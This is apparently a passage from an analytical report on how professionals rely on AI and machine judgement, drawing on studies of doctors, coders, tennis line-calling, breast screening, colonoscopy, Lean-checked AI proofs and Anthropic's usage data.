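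*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of how a model's errors affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, they planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% accuracy across all six cases, compared with 85% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

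All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The comparable gap between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment was about 40 points. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the doctors' training and experience evidently still left them vulnerable to wrong advice. Every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so it is unclear from the result how they would have done without it.

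Newer models would make fewer such errors. But the trial measures what happens after an error, and a better record could make those outcomes worse by giving doctors less reason to check, as it does for the hospital in the checking model.

### Finished work that its author cannot explain

A professional can also hand over so much of a task that she can no longer judge the result. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which 20 professionals at a large technology company thought aloud as they worked with a coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes for an assignment that the company had used to hire data scientists. Applicants normally had several days to complete it, without AI.

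The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in. The agent's usual way of doing this was circular. It might, for example, label employees as likely leavers if they attended few meetings, and then train a model to predict the label from the number of meetings. Such a model is more than 90% accurate because it reproduces the rule used to create the label, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well it predicts who will resign. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

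Ma and colleagues ranked participants by their own reports of their data-science experience and confidence, and counted eight as experts and 12 as novices.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for sound method | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
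| Noticed that their model was circular | 2 | 0 |

Novices completed more of the required work but understood it less well. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding because they could not explain how the model worked or say that the data lacked the key fact. Across the whole group, people with high understanding had completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for people with low understanding.

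The time limit explains part of this trade-off. A participant who spends ten minutes exploring the data has only 20 left for the rest, and the careful participants might also have finished if they had been given the usual several days. In many jobs, though, people do face tight deadlines, and a manager sees the notebook before anyone asks its author to explain it.

Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in what they produced, but their notebooks were no better. Participants' stated views on delegating were also only weakly related to how much they delegated once they started. Trust and skill are hard to separate in this study because the experts tended to be more trusting and only one of them was a sceptic. The participants were 20 volunteers from one company, so the figures are best read as descriptions of what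 these people did. Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies.

### When expertise protects judgement

Expertise helps most when there is an error to find and the expert looks for it. Both people who noticed the circular model were experts, as were the four participants who steered the agent's choice of method and criticised its work in detail. But three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them divided the work among three AI subagents, read none of their reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so he never applied his knowledge of data science.

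A judgement call contains no error for an expert to catch. According to IT之家, none of research experience, self-rated skill, education or trust in AI reliably protected the Greenfields analysts from the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 would reveal only large differences. Their training may even have made it easier to agree, because a statistician knows that both ways of weighting farms are respectable and has no grounds to object when the agent proposes one of them. To resist, she would need a reason to prefer the other option for this particular client, either from knowing the client's business or from having formed a view before seeing the agent's proposal.

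KIberblick suggests that people note which way they lean before writing a prompt, and ask the agent for the best case against its own proposal. Both steps take little effort. The 60% of analysts who switched sides show that having a view is not enough by itself, but their views may have been tentative, and nobody in the trial had to write one down and defend it.

Experts can also perform worse by relying on a machine too much or too little. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. They may have looked less carefully when the software marked nothing. However, six readers is a very small sample. If the researchers identified the most skilled readers by their unaided scores in the study, some decline was likely anyway, because unusually good results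 tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The software was also much weaker than current systems.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research on the opposite problem, in which expert users gradually disengage from AI support. In the paper's own experiment on personal finance decisions, the AI declined to advise some participants on some questions. Their response depended on how expert they believed they were, and the paper links the extra mental effort of deciding alone to staying engaged with the system. If that holds for professionals, an AI that sometimes withholds advice could both preserve their own judgement and make them more willing to use its advice.

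### Where the expertise comes from

Professionals gain the knowledge they need to catch a machine's errors largely by doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code). A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

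This result is awkward for employers who expect junior staff to supervise AI, since supervising code is mostly finding faults. But the study covered a single session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the gap would close after months of practice. A programmer who will always have an assistant may not need to remember the details of one library, but an understanding of why code fails is harder to do without.

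*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites an experiment with 21 programmers that found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to apply what they had done to a new problem. The paper also describes three memory experiments, each with 172 people, in which handing part of a task to an outside aid improved performance at the time but lowered scores on a later surprise test. Endoscopists' loss of skill after routine use of AI raises the question of whether established experts can keep their skills.

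How people used the assistant mattered as well as whether they had one. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had the AI write the code scored poorly, and those who repeatedly relied on it to debug their code scored lowest. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it produced, did much better. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) finds the same division in research on students. Students who delegated their work wholesale understood less, while some more active ways of working preserved understanding. The programmers chose how to use the AI, though, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

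## Machine judgement in tennis, cancer screening and mathematics

Most experiments on AI advice last an hour or two, which is too short to see an institution change its rules or its staff. Professional tennis, breast screening and mathematics have all handed part of their judging to machines in practice. In tennis, the machine's ruling on disputed calls was final long before machines replaced line judges. In breast screening, machines took over some of the work while radiologists continued to make the decisions. In mathematics, AI systems now produce major proofs, and mathematicians are still working out how to certify them.

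### Tennis: from reviewing calls to making them

A professional tennis match used to need up to nine line umpires, each watching particular lines and calling balls in or out, and a chair umpire who could overrule them. On most surfaces, players had no right to challenge the chair umpire's decision. Before Hawk-Eye had any official role, television broadcasters used it to reconstruct the ball's path from several cameras. The replays showed viewers when a call was wrong, so they had reason to believe the machine over the umpire.

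In March 2006 a tournament in Florida began letting players challenge a few calls in each set. If the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye contradicted the umpires, its verdict replaced theirs and was shown to the crowd on a screen. The line umpires still made every first call, without seeing what Hawk-Eye had recorded. The authority to settle a disputed call had moved to the machine, but the umpires had as much work as before.

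Tennis players must accept Hawk-Eye's call even when it may be wrong. The system's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, so it could misjudge a ball that lands a millimetre from the line.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied what umpires did once a machine could overrule them. They reconstructed the umpires' original calls in 698 men's matches by combining Hawk-Eye's record of where balls landed with records of players' challenges. In 109 of these matches, Hawk-Eye was recording but players could not yet challenge calls, so they show how umpires behaved without review.

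Umpires called more close balls in when their calls could be reviewed. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, their error rate fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that a wrong "in" call is easier to correct than a wrong "out" call. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. Either ruling can start an argument. Umpires do not seem to have been avoiding the mistake that players caught more often, because within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

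Umpires' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires made that call less often on later close balls, and the shift was larger when the overturned call had been "out".

Umpires' error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review than without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that umpires became careless because a machine would catch their errors. The hospital in the checking model, by contrast, stops looking when errors become rare. One reason may be that an umpire's error appears on a large screen within seconds, whereas a radiologist's may be discovered years later, in private.

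Umpires also kept more control under review than the rule suggests. The study's figures imply roughly three wrong calls near the lines in each match, about two of which stood because nobody challenged them.

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the gap between the changes just outside and just inside the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The study also cannot separate the effect of a machine reviewer from that of any reviewer. A panel of people watching slow-motion replays might have changed the umpires' calls in the same way.

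Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in umpires' behaviour justifies spending about 32% more on review than the umpires' old error rates would, if wrong "in" and "out" calls do equal harm and corrections cost nothing. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the change makes review worth less than the old error rates suggest.

### Wimbledon without line judges

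In 2025, a live electronic system took over the "out" and "fault" calls from line judges at Wimbledon. ATP Tour reported that the tournament decided to use it on every main-draw and qualifying court after testing it during the 2024 championships. According to RNZ (2025), the system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts.

On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when Kartal hit a ball well beyond the baseline and the line-calling system made no call. Someone had accidentally switched it off on one side of the court, and it had stayed off for a whole game. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* quotes the club's statement that the system missed three calls in that time. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of them himself without knowing that the system was off, and stopped play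 on the third.

Helwerth spent about a minute on the phone to the line-calling team while replays showed the ball was out (TNT Sports, 2025). He then ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, told him he had taken it away from her, and later won the match.

The news agency AP attributed the replayed point to the abolition of the old video review, which left the umpire with no official way to check the replay that television viewers were watching. That does not fully explain why he made no call himself. Gulf News reports that he had seen the ball land out, and he had already called two balls in the same game, so he could evidently make a call when the system did not. He may have doubted what he saw, or become used to leaving such decisions to the machine.

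The club blamed human error. eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* reported that the club then removed the option to switch ball-tracking off by hand. This prevents the same accident but doesn't help an umpire faced with a different fault, and RNZ reported another error by the system days later. Letting the umpire see a replay would have helped with both errors.

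Players had mixed opinions of the new system. Karen Khachanov told reporters that the courts seemed too big without line judges and that players felt lonely on them.

### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Looking again at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, does not immediately show whether the radiologist's verdict was right. A biopsy may soon settle whether a woman recalled for more tests has cancer, but if she is cleared, a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more. Doctors call a cancer that emerges between two screening rounds an interval cancer. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each scan to reduce the number of missed cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading.

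The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of this work in Sweden's public screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists advice on the scans.

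In this example of selective checking, the software therefore determined how many people would look at each scan, and radiologists judged what the scan showed.

The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage it showed only that detection had not fallen. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

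The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant rise in false positives. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Most of that saving follows from the design. If a tenth of scans score 10, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

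Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. The expert panel argues that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests to it that finding them was useful. This is some reassurance, but a small cancer might also have stayed harmless. Interval cancers, which screening misses and which later cause symptoms, are a better test because they were certainly worth finding.

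Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, so it provides good evidence that removing one radiologist from most readings did no harm, but weaker evidence that it improved screening. The panel also reports that screening with AI caught a significantly larger share of all cancers, and that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

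Random assignment makes these results persuasive. Both groups were screened by the same programme in the same period, so a change in the patients or the equipment would have affected them equally. But the trial compared two complete screening procedures, so the gain could have come from the on-screen advice, from sending the riskiest scans to two readers, or from both. It is also unclear from a higher detection rate whether radiologists formed their own views before accepting the software's assessment.

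Only one radiologist reads the scans that the software scores below 10, so it matters which cancers are among them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of the scans from women who later developed interval cancers. An upgrade that gives the top score to more of the cancers radiologists already find may therefore do little to help them find the ones they miss.

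In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was superior to conventional double reading. Two radiologists must still read every scan, but their judgement stays independent of the AI's.

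### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

MASAI measured how well radiologists worked with AI, but a hospital also needs to know how well its doctors would work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team in Poland, examined this using data from four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After introducing AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

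| Period | AI during the examination | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The first row suggests that the doctors may have done best before they had AI, but comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI improves detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy could therefore overstate its benefit if the doctors in the comparison group have been using AI on other days.

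A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The team had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

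The fall in detection rates remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences between patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would tend to happen by chance even if AI had no effect.

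If AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for its effect. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills are unlikely to have simply drifted over time, because experienced doctors' skills rarely change much in a few months. For the same reason, it is unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have paid less attention when the software was not there to prompt them, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest. Retraining would help with lost skill, whereas inattention might improve as soon as a department started reporting each doctor's unaided results.

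The study does not show how serious the missed adenomas were. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a real change. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from working with AI.

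A stronger study would have randomly chosen which centres received AI and compared unaided detection in the two groups over the same months. The suspension of screening would then have affected both groups alike, leaving AI as the main difference between them.

### Mathematics: two ways to certify a machine's proof

In mathematics, AI has taken over work that only specialists could do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for infinitely many values of n, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

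Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published their own version of it. One of them, Daniel Litt, recalls in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) that OpenAI approached him because he knew the number theory involved, and that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct. Another, Will Sawin, saw how to simplify it by using one prime number instead of the many the model had used.

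Not all of these nine judged the proof for themselves. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, but that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it. His confidence rests partly on colleagues who understand the details, much as Hardwig said a layperson's confidence rests on experts.

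Alon and colleagues checked the model's proof and wrote their own version, which is simpler, somewhat more general and complete in a few pages. They also traced the proof's key ideas to earlier work by number theorists. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, writes that the model's proof was completely valid but that people significantly improved it. Because these mathematicians reworked the argument and understand it, readers can ask them about it.

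OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof-checking language Lean. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Finding nine experts to check each paper would be impossible, so mathematicians increasingly use computers to check proofs.

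The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was disproved this way in December 2026. It stated that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, through a reversible map with no tears or jumps, also matches it smoothly, through a map with no kinks in either direction. An internal OpenAI model constructed a counterexample, and the proof passed Lean's checks.

### How a proof checker works

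A mathematician who uses Lean writes definitions, statements and proofs in an unambiguous language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, she first defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. She then takes two even numbers, 2 × j and 2 × k, and gives j + k as the whole number that shows their sum is even, because 2 × j + 2 × k = 2 × (j + k).

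The kernel, a relatively small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or the axioms, which are the assumptions that everything else rests on. It applies the same test to a proof by an unreliable AI system as to one by a professor, so a reader can accept a proof that passes without trusting the system that wrote it.

A reader does have to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step so that they can work on the rest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to list every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals missing steps and any convenient assumptions the author has added. Lean's three standard axioms are harmless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its AI's proof, which took about eleven days, uses only those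 three.

The manual recommends more caution with code that might mislead the user, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. For these proofs, a person writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The kernel itself could still contain errors. Xena notes that Lean has had one bug that threatened its soundness. Independent kernels would make it less likely that such a bug went unnoticed.

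### Whether the statement means what its author intended

Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone entering the theorem in Lean accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ, the equation could never hold, and a proof would take a few lines. Lean would rightly accept that proof, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

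People therefore have to read the final statement and every definition it uses. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it can still be difficult. A statement about four-dimensional spaces, for example, relies on far more intricate definitions than Fermat's Last Theorem does.

The written paper may also contain an argument that Lean has not checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many, and the lead paper uses a different method from the Lean proof. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is delighted that the lead paper builds on techniques Morrison helped develop, and jokes that without a Lean proof of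 that part "maybe it is nonsense". Morrison has started that proof and invites others to contribute, with or without AI.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, find a similar gap in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They report that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the written paper. They also show that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer is guaranteed to solve. But a mathematician can still check a single carefully written statement. If that statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the paper's own argument is wrong.

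The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has a milder version of this problem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the final statement is the right one but that some intermediate results differ from those in the papers the proof follows. None of the differences he examined was an error. He used one AI agent to compare the papers with the code and another to challenge its report, so machines can help even with the question that the proof checker does not answer.

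Proof checkers can also correct people. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete version of the proof in Lean, a proof checker. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of code. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than four years.

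In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton and colleagues report that their formalization exposed a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. They proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had relied on the result because they trusted its authors and the journals that published it.

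### Which results matter

A proof checker cannot show whether a theorem was worth proving, and the size of an improvement is a poor guide. In the version of the unit distance proof by Alon and colleagues, the gain in the exponent is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, far too small to notice with any number of points that anyone could draw. The result still matters because Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed gain, however small, and most experts probably believed the conjecture.

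Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and his answer for the unit distance result is a qualified yes. The proof shows that deep number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed such tools, and several experts told Scientific American that it would have been mathematically richer (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

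Litt observes that people and AI systems also come to their problems differently. A mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. AI's best independent work has come from going through long lists of problems and solving some of them. People wrote those lists, so they still had a large influence on what the AI worked on. That could change, as Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions before long.

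### How easily each verdict can be verified

The three fields differ greatly in how soon, and how surely, anyone can find out that a verdict was wrong.

| | Line call | Mammogram | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people check the verdict | Look at a replay | Do a biopsy, or wait to see whether cancer appears | Run the checker again |
| How long it takes | Seconds | Days after a recall, often years after an all-clear | Usually far less time than finding the proof |
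| What may stay uncertain | Balls within a few millimetres of the line | Whether a cancer would ever have caused harm | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Who has the final say | The system | Radiologists | Mathematicians collectively |

It is easier to have good grounds for trusting a machine when people can check its judgements quickly and reliably. Tennis officials could compare Hawk-Eye with replays for years before they gave it the line judges' work. To get comparable evidence about software that reads mammograms, a hospital needs to follow tens of thousands of women for years, and it may need to repeat part of the study when the software changes. In mathematics, people can check each proof separately, so a model's record on earlier problems hardly matters.

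A check is useful only if someone can do it when it is needed. Television viewers could verify the missed call at Wimbledon within seconds, but the umpire had no access to the replay. Mathematicians can run Lean on any proof written for it, but more than half of OpenAI's October papers came with no Lean code.

An institution can also leave decisions to people even when they are easy to verify. Major League Baseball introduced an automated system for judging balls and strikes in 2026, and Almog and colleagues describe it as a challenge system, like the one tennis adopted twenty years earlier. For now, umpires still call each pitch first, although a machine can check their calls almost at once. Wimbledon stopped using its challenge system in 2025.

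## What usage records show about who decides

Most decisions that people make with AI don't end in a verdict that others can examine, as line calls, mammograms and proofs do, but AI companies keep logs of the conversations. The logs record what people asked and how the AI replied in ordinary use, rather than on tasks chosen by an experimenter. They usually end before anyone acts on the answer.

### How a conversation becomes a number

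Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Claude read conversations for its researchers, because nobody could read a million of them and privacy rules keep researchers from reading most of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains how its analysis tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), works. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

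The results depend on the wording of the researcher's question, and a poorly worded one can put conversations in the wrong category. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. Three outside teams that used the tool in spring 2026 could not do that, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

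### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model lists all the meaningful decisions and divides them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). The model then credits each decision to the user or to Claude.

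On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

The user's overall share depends on how many planning and execution decisions a session contains. With 10 of each, a typical user would make 9 of the 20, or 45%. With 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the user would make 15 of the 50, or 30%. The method also gives every decision in a category the same weight, so choosing which file to edit counts as much as choosing a programming language that a company may have to keep using for years.

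Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert. Each prompt led to about 5 actions by Claude and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

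Much of this gap reflects differences in the tasks and the users. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to a factor of about 1.41, compared with 2.4 before adjustment.

Experts evidently delegate more work with each instruction, but they may not delegate more of the decisions. The number of actions alone does not show who is in control, because a long run of actions can follow either a precise instruction that settles the important questions in advance or one that settles very little. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

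Sessions with more expert users also went better. Novice sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. These comparisons are partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. Claude has less reason to correct a user whose session is going well, so that user may look more expert.

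### Stating a decision and shaping it

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to add customer login to a website. Claude describes two methods and recommends one, and the user tells it to go ahead. A model reading the transcript could credit the decision to the user, who gave final approval, or to Claude, which proposed the options and recommended one. Either label would leave out the other's important contribution.

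Such exchanges are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops).

A log could show users making most of the planning decisions even if the agent had determined most of them. In the Greenfields trial, the side an agent was randomly assigned to favor determined about 72% of analysts' choices. Suppose a log credits users with 70 of every 100 planning decisions, but the agent had already recommended an option in 40 of those 70. If its recommendation determined 72% of the 40, the agent determined about 29 of them, which leaves users with 41 of the 100. The figure of 40 is invented, and the Greenfields agent had instructions to argue for one side, so the real effect may be much smaller.

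People may also decide more than logs show. A team may agree on an approach in a meeting and then type only "continue with the plan". Other users leave details to the agent because they don't care about them. For example, a manager who doesn't care which file holds a piece of code loses nothing by letting Claude choose.

Users seem to exercise some judgement over plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most single actions are probably harmless, so approving 97% could be reasonable, although Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. A habit of approving without reading cannot easily explain why users reject 39% of plans. But it is unclear how many of the accepted plans resemble what users would have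 chosen themselves.

### Delegation in chat since 2025

Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides a longer record of delegation. It sorts conversations into five types and counts two as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over the task but gives Claude feedback as needed. The other three types count as augmentation, or collaborative use: learning about a topic, working through a task together, and asking for feedback on one's own work.

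| Claude.ai conversations from | Directive | All automated use | Collaborative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

More than half of the rise in directive use seen in August, which had suggested that people were rapidly learning to hand over whole tasks, had disappeared by November. In the next edition, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use rose slightly again in February 2026.

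People may have taken back some of the work between August and November, but other things also changed. Claude.ai gained features such as file creation and memory, which may have encouraged people to work with it in rounds. Anthropic also switched the model that labels the conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effects of such changes as modest, but the shifts in automated and collaborative use were also small, at 4 and 5 points. Relabelling the August conversations with the newer model would show how much of the shift came from changing the labeller.

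Users can hand over a whole task without handing over many decisions. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French automates the task but leaves Claude little to decide. In January 2026, the index therefore added a separate 1-to-5 scale of how much decision-making users leave to Claude. Anthropic found an average of about 3.5 in the November conversations.

The average rose slightly in February, although collaborative use also rose. Both can rise because a user can go through many rounds with Claude on a task that leaves Claude much to decide, such as designing a game. Whether delegation appears to be increasing may therefore depend on which measure is used.

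The June 2026 edition used the scale to compare products. It was still the latest edition in mid-November, when the index's Anthropic data page was marked as last updated on 26 June.

### When work leaves the chat window

Chat records alone can make it look as if people are taking work back when they are delegating more. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chatbot and fully hand over 45 of them. They then move 20 coding tasks to an agent, including 15 of the 45. Of the 80 tasks left in chat, 30 are handed over, so the share falls from 45% to 37.5%. But if the agent does all 20 coding tasks with little human involvement, the total number handed over rises from 45 to 50.

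By February 2026, coding was moving from chat to more automated use. Anthropic reports that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in its API, the channel through which other software uses Claude. About three quarters of API interactions were already automated in November 2025, a much higher share than in chat.

The API records can make a single large act of delegation look like many minor requests, because Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller calls and the index labels them as separate tasks.

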